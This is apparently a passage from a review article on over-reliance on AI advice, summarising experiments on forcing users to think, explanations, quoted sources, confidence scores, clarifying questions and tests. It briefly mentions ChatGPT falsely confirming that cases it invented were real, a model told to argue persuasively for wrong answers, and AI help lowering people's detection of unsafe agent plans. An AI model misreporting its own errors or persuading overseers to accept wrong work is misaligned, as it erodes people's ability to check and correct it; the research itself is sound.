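| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Would like to use the system often (out of 5) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Found the system complex (out of 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Forcing people to think first reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but left it at nearly half. On the meals the AI got wrong, people working without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Compared with that baseline, wrong suggestions made people who saw plain explanations miss about 84% of the ingredients they could have found alone, and those who were forced to think first miss about 45%.

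Yet forcing did not improve results across all the meals, because people also resisted more good suggestions, which mostly cancelled the gain from resisting bad ones. Since the AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, the averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with plain explanations and about 67% with forcing.

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This finding comes from correlations between ratings and performance, and the average ratings show a milder dislike. People found designs that forced them to think more complex than plain explanations, but they were not significantly less willing to use these designs, and they preferred them to having no AI.

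Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Among those who enjoy it more, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57%. Among the others, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think, and might widen the gap between the two groups.

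That conclusion is plausible but not firm. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The contrast was clearer on the harder test of also choosing the best replacement, where only the first group improved significantly. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The people who enjoy thinking also trusted forcing less and were less willing to use it.

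### Giving reasons to a language model

People often use language models for tasks that, unlike the meal task, have several acceptable answers. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested forcing on a task of this kind in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to make four sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data.

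All the students saw a note that AI can make mistakes. Of the 129 in the main comparison, 65 only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Those who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the others accepted 65%. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% vs. 81%), though that difference could be due to chance. This result is better than the meal experiment's because the students became more selective without becoming more suspicious of everything. The researchers planted the errors, so it matters little that GPT-4.1 is no longer a current model.

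Many of the reasons students gave for accepting flawed suggestions were superficial, such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable". One student accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice". Students could write a reason without looking up the references, so they could think about whether more evidence would help and never learn that this evidence did not exist.

The effect of such a step also depends on what people have to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks in which GPT-4o produced a plan and a draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving a final judgement, some participants had to identify what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan. Others had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it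 changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People asked about assumptions over-relied least, people asked "what if" over-relied most, and the difference between them was significant. But neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't show that either question is better than none. Asking both was no better, although participants rated the combination most helpful. In the paper's adjusted analysis, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback. That may be a scoring mix-up, since the same analysis also reverses which tasks were harder.

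Designs that force people to think can also fail in more serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three such designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

### Effects on right and wrong advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* found that a disclaimer, highlighting and an implied answer all reduced over-reliance. It also reports how each affected the use of correct advice. Participants answered difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They first answered each question on their own, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again, with a small bonus for being right.

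The disclaimer was a reminder to verify the information. The highlighting marked words in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. With the implied answer, the model argued for one option without naming it, or gave the steps of an estimate but left out the last calculation.

The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice counts as right if it would have improved the person's estimate, and any move towards it counts as following it.

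| Form of the advice | Logic: followed right advice | Logic: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed right advice | Jars: followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the logic questions, people followed significantly less of the wrong advice when the design used highlighting or left out the answer. They also followed less of the right advice, though those drops could be due to chance. The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, and it did so only on the logic questions.

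Leaving out the AI's answer had the largest effect in the jar task, but it reduced people's use of good and bad advice about equally. They had to finish the calculation to learn what the AI recommended, and some may have decided their own guess was good enough. If so, the design made the advice harder to use and didn't help people judge it.

Everyone had already answered once alone, so the comparison shows only what these changes add for people who have thought about the question. The changes might have a larger effect on someone who goes straight to the chatbot, or a smaller one if she has no answer of her own to fall back on.

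### Evidence without a verdict

A tool can also help people weigh the options without recommending one. Tim Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it "evaluative AI". *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a tool for diagnosing skin conditions. The tool rules out unlikely conditions, lists several plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and gives the evidence for and against each.

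Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version for judging whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. It scores each feature of the house with a "weight of evidence":

weight = log [ P(feature | this price) / P(feature | any other price) ]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace, compared with 20% of the others. A fireplace is three times as likely in a high-priced house, so its weight is log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. Having no fireplace is half as likely in a high-priced house (40% vs. 80%), so its weight is log 0.5, or about −0.7, which counts against a high price.

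One group of participants saw the AI's predicted price and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence, and a third saw the weights for all three prices but no prediction. The third group made more accurate decisions than the other two. Compared with people who saw the prediction, they relied less on the AI when it was wrong but were slightly more likely to go against it when it was right.

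In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Some participants never saw a recommendation and had to click to see the evidence for and against. They did no better than the other groups and engaged only superficially with the evidence.

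The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. The house-price tool had six features and displayed the evidence automatically, while the income tool had 20 and showed it only when people asked. Reading evidence about 20 features may take as much effort as judging the person unaided. Both studies used simple statistical models rather than chatbots.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model tool that shows food scientists the facts it has retrieved before it reveals the answer. Six scientists tried it, and some traced problems in an answer back to the evidence. But the scientists could not detect missing information that they didn't already know.

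A tool can also challenge the user's draft instead of writing one. The tenant could write her own letter, and the chatbot would ask where the sixty days came from. But she could still accept a bad criticism as readily as a bad answer. Students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues wrote their own proposals, yet when they didn't have to give reasons, they accepted about two-thirds of the flawed advice on them.

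### Time, annoyance and habit

Among students who did not simply accept everything, those who had to give reasons spent a median of about five minutes on the eight suggestions, compared with two minutes for those who didn't have to. With the extra three minutes, each student accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion on average. That was worthwhile when half the suggestions were flawed. If only one in 20 were flawed and the step worked equally well, it would take about half an hour of extra work to avoid accepting one.

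Forcing people to think before every decision is therefore worthwhile only if errors are common or serious. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend adding friction at critical decision points, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest steps only where they are likely to improve the decision. A chatbot might ask the tenant to copy out the relevant clause before it drafts her notice, but not before it gives her a recipe. But the tool has to identify which decisions matter, and it may not detect that a casual question about notice periods will lead to a letter.

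Some users find the extra step irritating. One of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful", and another felt that the "what if" question interrupted their thinking. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers using AI to generate ideas, one participant copied the AI's output word for word when nothing slowed them down, yet rejected friction outright. The users who most need a forcing step may be the first to switch it off if they can.

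People may also get used to these designs. A student who has to justify each suggestion she accepts may well, after hundreds of them, type "worth adding" without reading the suggestion. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings in chatbots, notes that people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings. *Can't Stop* (2026) raises the concern that, as the novelty fades, users may gradually ignore prompts that interrupt endless scrolling through short videos. The forcing experiments were too short to test whether this happens. The one with meals took about 15 minutes, and the one with logic questions and jars took about ten.

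### Shortcut or saving?

If people use a ready answer as a substitute for thinking, making them think first should lead them to accept fewer wrong answers. It often does, which supports the shortcut explanation. But these designs also reduce the time and effort that accepting saves. Someone who has already chosen an ingredient has done the work that accepting would have spared her, and someone who has to wait 30 seconds can think during the wait with little added delay.

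The economy explanation therefore predicts much the same result. Its premise, that people prefer to avoid mental effort, is well supported. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people showed this preference across a large range of tasks.

The student experiment helps a little to separate the two. A third group could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, accepting took as many clicks as rejecting, yet 31% still accepted all eight, so saving clicks was evidently not the main reason. Among those who also had to write reasons, 16% accepted all eight, but the groups were small and the difference from 31% was not quite statistically significant.

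Students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so the extra work alone can't explain why they rejected more of the flawed suggestions but no more of the sound ones. At least some of them must have thought about what they were reading. Someone who believes people skip checking to save effort could reply that thinking took relatively little extra effort once students had to write something anyway.

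The shortcut explanation fits the meal experiment less well. Under that explanation, answering first should have worked better than a 30-second wait, because answering requires some thought, while people can spend the wait looking at their phones. The researchers found no significant difference between the three designs, but with only about 50 people using each design, they could have missed a moderate difference.

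A more direct test would have some users copy out a fixed sentence before accepting an answer and others write a reason of the same length. If copying reduced over-reliance as much as giving reasons did, the extra effort of accepting would be enough to explain the effect. If only giving reasons helped, the thinking itself would matter.

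## Designs that make checking cheaper and invite revision

Making people think first adds work to every answer, including the correct ones. A designer can instead make checking easier, so that people who would have skipped it find it worthwhile. Designers most often try to do this by having the tool explain the reasons for its answer.

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify the answer with less work than solving the problem themselves. Suppose someone asks a tool which two whole numbers greater than one multiply to make 8,633. Finding them by hand means trying one divisor after another, but if the tool replies "89 and 97", they can check the answer with a single multiplication. Now suppose they ask for the total of 40 receipts, and the tool replies "£8,633" and explains that it added every receipt and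 included the tax. Even if the explanation is true, they would still have to add up the receipts to check the total.

Most explanations tested in experiments, like the one for the receipts, have not let people verify the answer. For example, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list age and previous convictions as the most important factors. A judge can then see what drove the prediction, but not whether it will come true. Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In 24 it did not, and the explanation did not clearly help people and AI do better together than either did alone in any of these. In the other five, which included the mazes used by Vasconcelos and colleagues, it did.

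Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were out, and deciding what counts as verifiable takes some judgement, so the numbers support the theory less strongly than they appear to. But others can test the theory's predictions. For example, a path drawn through a maze shows that there is a way out, but it doesn't help much with finding the nearest of three exits, because the other two might be nearer. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit from seeing the shortest paths to all three.

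When answers are easy to verify, even a poor tool is useful. In one example, a person classifies 50% of images correctly and an AI only 10%. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she takes those answers and classifies the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

### Sources, passages and explanations

If Fok and Weld are right, a passage from the original document should help people more than a fluent explanation of why the answer is correct. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a study of 162 people, who judged 15 AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

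The last two rows of this table are estimates calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

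The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people given the explanation missed more than half of the errors. People given the three paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected correct answers most often, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people given the full text were more accurate than people given the explanation.

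The test was unfair to the explanations because Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check it. The model sometimes pointed out a mistake anyway. The result shows how misleading a well-argued case for a wrong answer can be, but a model told to look for faults might help people more.

The best aid also depends on how common errors are. If only one answer in 20 were wrong and people behaved the same way, those with the explanation would judge about 95% of answers correctly, even though they would miss most of the errors. Those with the article would judge 90% correctly, and those with the paragraphs 84%.

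People may rely less on an explanation when they also have the evidence. Warren and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, with an AI verdict on each and two documents they could open in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people also read an explanation of the verdict, some read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. They could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

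People used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the three groups. Explanations replaced some reading, since 83% of people without one opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of people with one. Warren and colleagues plausibly credit the evidence with helping people judge the AI, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Participants could also reject a verdict without finding the right answer, which made rejecting one easier than it usually is.

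Putting the documents in the same window probably mattered. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had people answer factual questions using a language model's replies, half of which were wrong. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Yet according to Warren and colleagues, people clicked a link only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that the links may have helped mainly because the sources were credible. If so, links would help less when a chatbot cites a respectable website that doesn't support its answer.

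The most useful reply to the tenant would quote the notice clause beside the answer, so that she could compare "sixty days" with the wording of her lease. If the reply gave only a clause number, she would have to find the clause herself, and a general explanation of notice periods would give her nothing to compare. But if a later page of the lease changes the notice period, the quotation will look like proof and still mislead her, and she will find that out only by reading the whole lease.

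### Showing how sure the AI is

The AI's stated certainty influenced people in the fact-checking experiment. They used 62.6% of its verdicts when the certainty was above 50% and 46.5% when it was below. But the percentage could not help them identify wrong verdicts, because Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that certainty was high equally often for right and wrong verdicts.

A stated confidence level can be informative if it tracks accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. It judged 87.7% of them correctly. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of people working without help. Using people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the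 AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the people judging the uncertain sentences also saw search results and quoted evidence. When they also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied too much on the AI. The AI's confidence seems more useful for choosing which answers to check than as a number for users to interpret.

Choosing in this way still leaves many errors unchecked. Judging from the figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and no person would have looked at about 125 of them because the AI's confidence on those sentences was above the cut-off. As people got better with practice, evidence also stopped helping them, and the versions that included the AI's own judgement began to do harm. A design that helps beginners may therefore need testing again on people who have used it for a month.

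### Help that leaves fewer errors caught

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions were about AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. For each question, the researchers generally used the most common answer from three people.

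Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with a short reason for each. Still others used a version in which Google's Gemini split the question into subtasks and filled in the ones it was confident about, which people could then edit. The table shows how often people's combined answer was correct.

| | Alone | Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | Pre-filled subtasks (Gemini) |
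|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people did better on the questions the AI got right, by 7.3 points with the candidate answers and 11.5 points with the subtasks. Sonnet got about 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. People working alone answered about 127 of those correctly, while people who saw its candidate answers got about 71. If their job was to catch the AI's mistakes, seeing the candidate answers cut the number they caught by almost half.

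Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons rather than proof that the help caused the drop. They also counted an answer as wrong if the model got the question wrong when working alone, though people may have seen a different answer on their screens. Neither assistant could search the web, which may be why the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. But in one group of agent tasks, people also recognised 81.2% of unsafe plans with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the subtasks, compared with 89.7% alone.

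Showing people the candidate answers should have made errors easier to notice, since one candidate was sometimes right when the answer Sonnet preferred was wrong. In those cases, people who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another, which is worse than chance, even though the researchers had hidden Sonnet's preference. People may have found the wrong answer more plausible for the same reasons that Sonnet preferred it, or Sonnet's argument for it may have been better.

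Another option is to collect answers from both a person and the AI, and have software choose between them. This can correct the AI only where the person is right and the AI is wrong. That was the case for 8.9% of the questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where combining the two sets of judgements raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone. In the newer study the share was 12.7% for Sonnet, which left more room for improvement. But the selection methods that Shi and colleagues tried did slightly worse, on average, than always using whichever source was better overall.

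### Asking before answering

Designers can also encourage people to revise more. Users who refine their requests question the answers more often, but encouraging people to ask again may not make them more accurate. Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then return to the same questions with suggested follow-ups such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

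The shop manager who asked for her average monthly sales didn't know that her request had left a choice open. If the chatbot had asked whether to include the current month, she could have made that choice without having to spot it herself. Many assistants now ask clarifying questions like this before they answer.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such questions with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each task had three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's recommendation. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the requirements.

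In the smart lock task, for example, someone needed the lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether she would rather fit it herself or pay an installer. A faulty recommendation matched her choice but was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
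| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Recommendations people asked to change because of a preference | 19% | 11% |

Without the questions, the assistant chose between the preferences at random, so people had more reason to ask for changes. Some of the extra acceptance therefore reflects better recommendations. People who answered questions were also more satisfied and felt better understood.

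But they were more likely to miss a mistake in a part of the recommendation that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations unchanged when the mistake was in such a part, and 43% when it was elsewhere. In their requests for changes, they pointed out the mistake 23% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. Being asked about installation may make the whole subject feel settled, including the deadline. Or people may see their own choice reflected in the recommendation and take that as a sign that the rest is right. Zheng and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

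Noticing a mistake didn't always lead people to correct it. Participants who later said they had noticed a broken requirement still left the paragraph containing it unchanged 24% of the time. Some may have claimed to notice it only after the researchers pointed it out.

The questions didn't significantly change people's trust in the assistant, but people felt less need to double-check its recommendations. A company that measured only trust and satisfaction would conclude that the questions had worked well. Zheng and colleagues propose that the system run extra checks on whatever it has asked about and prompt users to compare the result with their requirements, but they did not test either idea.

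### Assumptions and alternative drafts

A tool can also answer straight away and state what it assumed. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes a spreadsheet assistant built at Microsoft Research that writes code in response to a request, then translates the code back into plain steps that the user can edit. In the paper's example, a request for average monthly sales produces the step "Column sales divided by 12". The shop manager, who has less than six months of records, would see at once that 12 is the wrong number. If the chatbot had replied only with an average, she would have had to work backwards to find the mistake.

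*VArify*, a food-science tool by Lee and colleagues, lets users see and correct how the system has interpreted their question. In the developers' example from an early version, someone asks why spinach is good for gout. A table beside the chat lists gout but not spinach, which means the system hasn't looked up spinach. The user still has to notice that a row is missing, which is harder than noticing a wrong number.

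Both tools make a misunderstanding visible, but neither paper shows that people catch more errors this way. Gordon and colleagues present theirs as a design, and Lee and colleagues did not compare *VArify* with another tool. People might also scroll past a long list of assumptions. A trial could show some users the three assumptions that would change the answer most, show others all of them, and count how many wrong assumptions each group corrected.

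Gordon and colleagues also recommend offering users several options. Shi and colleagues' result suggests this may not work well if users have to pick the correct option unaided. Several drafts may be more useful when the tool points out where they disagree. In Kim and colleagues' small study, ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car came out in 2008, then changed the year to 2006. The participant noticed the change, asked three more times about separate facts and reached the right answer.

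Comparing drafts can't reveal a mistake they all share, and agreement may make that mistake more convincing. If the manager gets three drafts of her sales report and all three include the half-finished month in the average, she has more reason to trust the wrong average than if she had seen only one draft.

### Edits in pieces

When people ask a chatbot to improve a document, it usually returns a complete new version, and they have to work out what has changed. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 64 office workers, 17% of whom said they copied the new version as it was. The researchers built InkSync, an editor that marks proposed changes in the user's own text so they can accept or dismiss each one. It can also warn them when a change adds new information and suggest web searches to verify it.

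Laban and colleagues tested the warnings and searches with 35 people who were tailoring travel emails to a customer. They deliberately made about half of the assistant's suggestions false. When people could accept or dismiss each change but had no warnings or searches, they kept out 23.4% of the false suggestions, compared with 43.5% when they had both. When someone also audited the finished email, the two stages together stopped or detected 73% of the false suggestions.

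So people who could review each change separately still let through more than three-quarters of the false ones. Splitting up the edits showed them what had changed but not whether it was true. The searches helped them check that, and each check took 44 seconds on average. But participants used the version with warnings second, so part of the improvement may have come from practice or growing suspicion of the assistant.

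Separate edits can also save time and make mistakes easier to notice. In an earlier experiment, people worked faster with the same editor than with an ordinary chatbot beside their draft, though their emails were not significantly better. If the tenant asks for a friendlier letter and one of the marked changes turns "ninety days" into "sixty days", she has a good chance of seeing it. If she received a complete new letter, she would have to remember the old number to notice the change.

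### Tests for silent errors

A program can give wrong results without visibly failing. Gordon and colleagues describe a spreadsheet tool called ColDeco that groups rows according to how the generated code handled them. In their example, code that builds initials from first, middle and last names works for most rows but returns nothing for some, presumably those without a middle name. The user can look at one row from each group instead of scrolling through thousands of rows.

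This works when the faulty rows look different from the others. It wouldn't reveal the error in *Looks Fine to Me* where the program ignored refunds, because the program still gave a plausible balance for every member. Catching that error takes a test with a known answer, such as a £50 charge followed by a £50 refund. A tool could suggest this test and ask the user what the balance should be before it shows the result.

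If the model writes both the program and the expected answer, it may make the same mistake twice. For example, a model that handles refunds incorrectly could write a test that expects a balance of £50 instead of zero, and a program with the same error would pass. Gordon and colleagues warn against relying on a language model to check itself. They give the example of a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had invented were real, and it replied that they were.

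Tests can also reassure people too much, as the required checks did for some programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*. Shi and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate tests to help people judge work they couldn't have done themselves, but they didn't try this. A useful trial would compare tests that the model writes alone with tests for which the user supplies the expected result.

### One request in two interfaces

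Suppose a woman is going on holiday in eight days and wants her neighbour to feed the cat. She gives a chatbot the dates of her trip and asks it to choose a smart lock with a keypad that costs under £200 and can be working within a week, and to set up a door code for her neighbour. The chatbot recommends a lock and produces a code, but its plan has four faults.

In this invented example, an ordinary chat window gives her a few confidently worded paragraphs with the code at the end. The other interface asks a question first, states its assumptions, quotes its sources, compares the plan with her requirements and tests the code. The table shows where each fault would become apparent.

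| Fault | Single answer | Interface with checking aids |
|---|---|---|
| The lock takes two weeks to arrive | In the text, if she compares it with her deadline | A checklist puts "within 7 days" next to "14 days" |
| The keypad costs extra, which brings the total to £240 | On the seller's page, if she opens it | A quotation from the seller's page appears beside the price |
| The lock doesn't fit her type of door, which she never mentioned | When she tries to install it | The chatbot asks about the door, or states "Assumes a wooden door" |
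| The code expires a day before she returns | When the neighbour can't get in | A test tries the code on every day of the trip |

She can then keep the recommended lock, replace only the delivery option, or ask for a different lock. If she changes the lock, the tool has to run the checklist and the test again, because a new lock may introduce new faults.

The quotation has the best experimental support of these aids. The question about her door would probably prevent a bad purchase, but Zheng and colleagues' results suggest it could also make her less likely to notice a late delivery. That makes the checklist more important, though the experiments described here didn't test one. The code test is also only a proposal.

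Some faults would get past all of these aids. If the seller's page wrongly lists delivery in five days, the quotation will be accurate and the checklist will show that the plan meets her deadline. Unless she phones the shop first, she won't discover the error until the lock fails to arrive.
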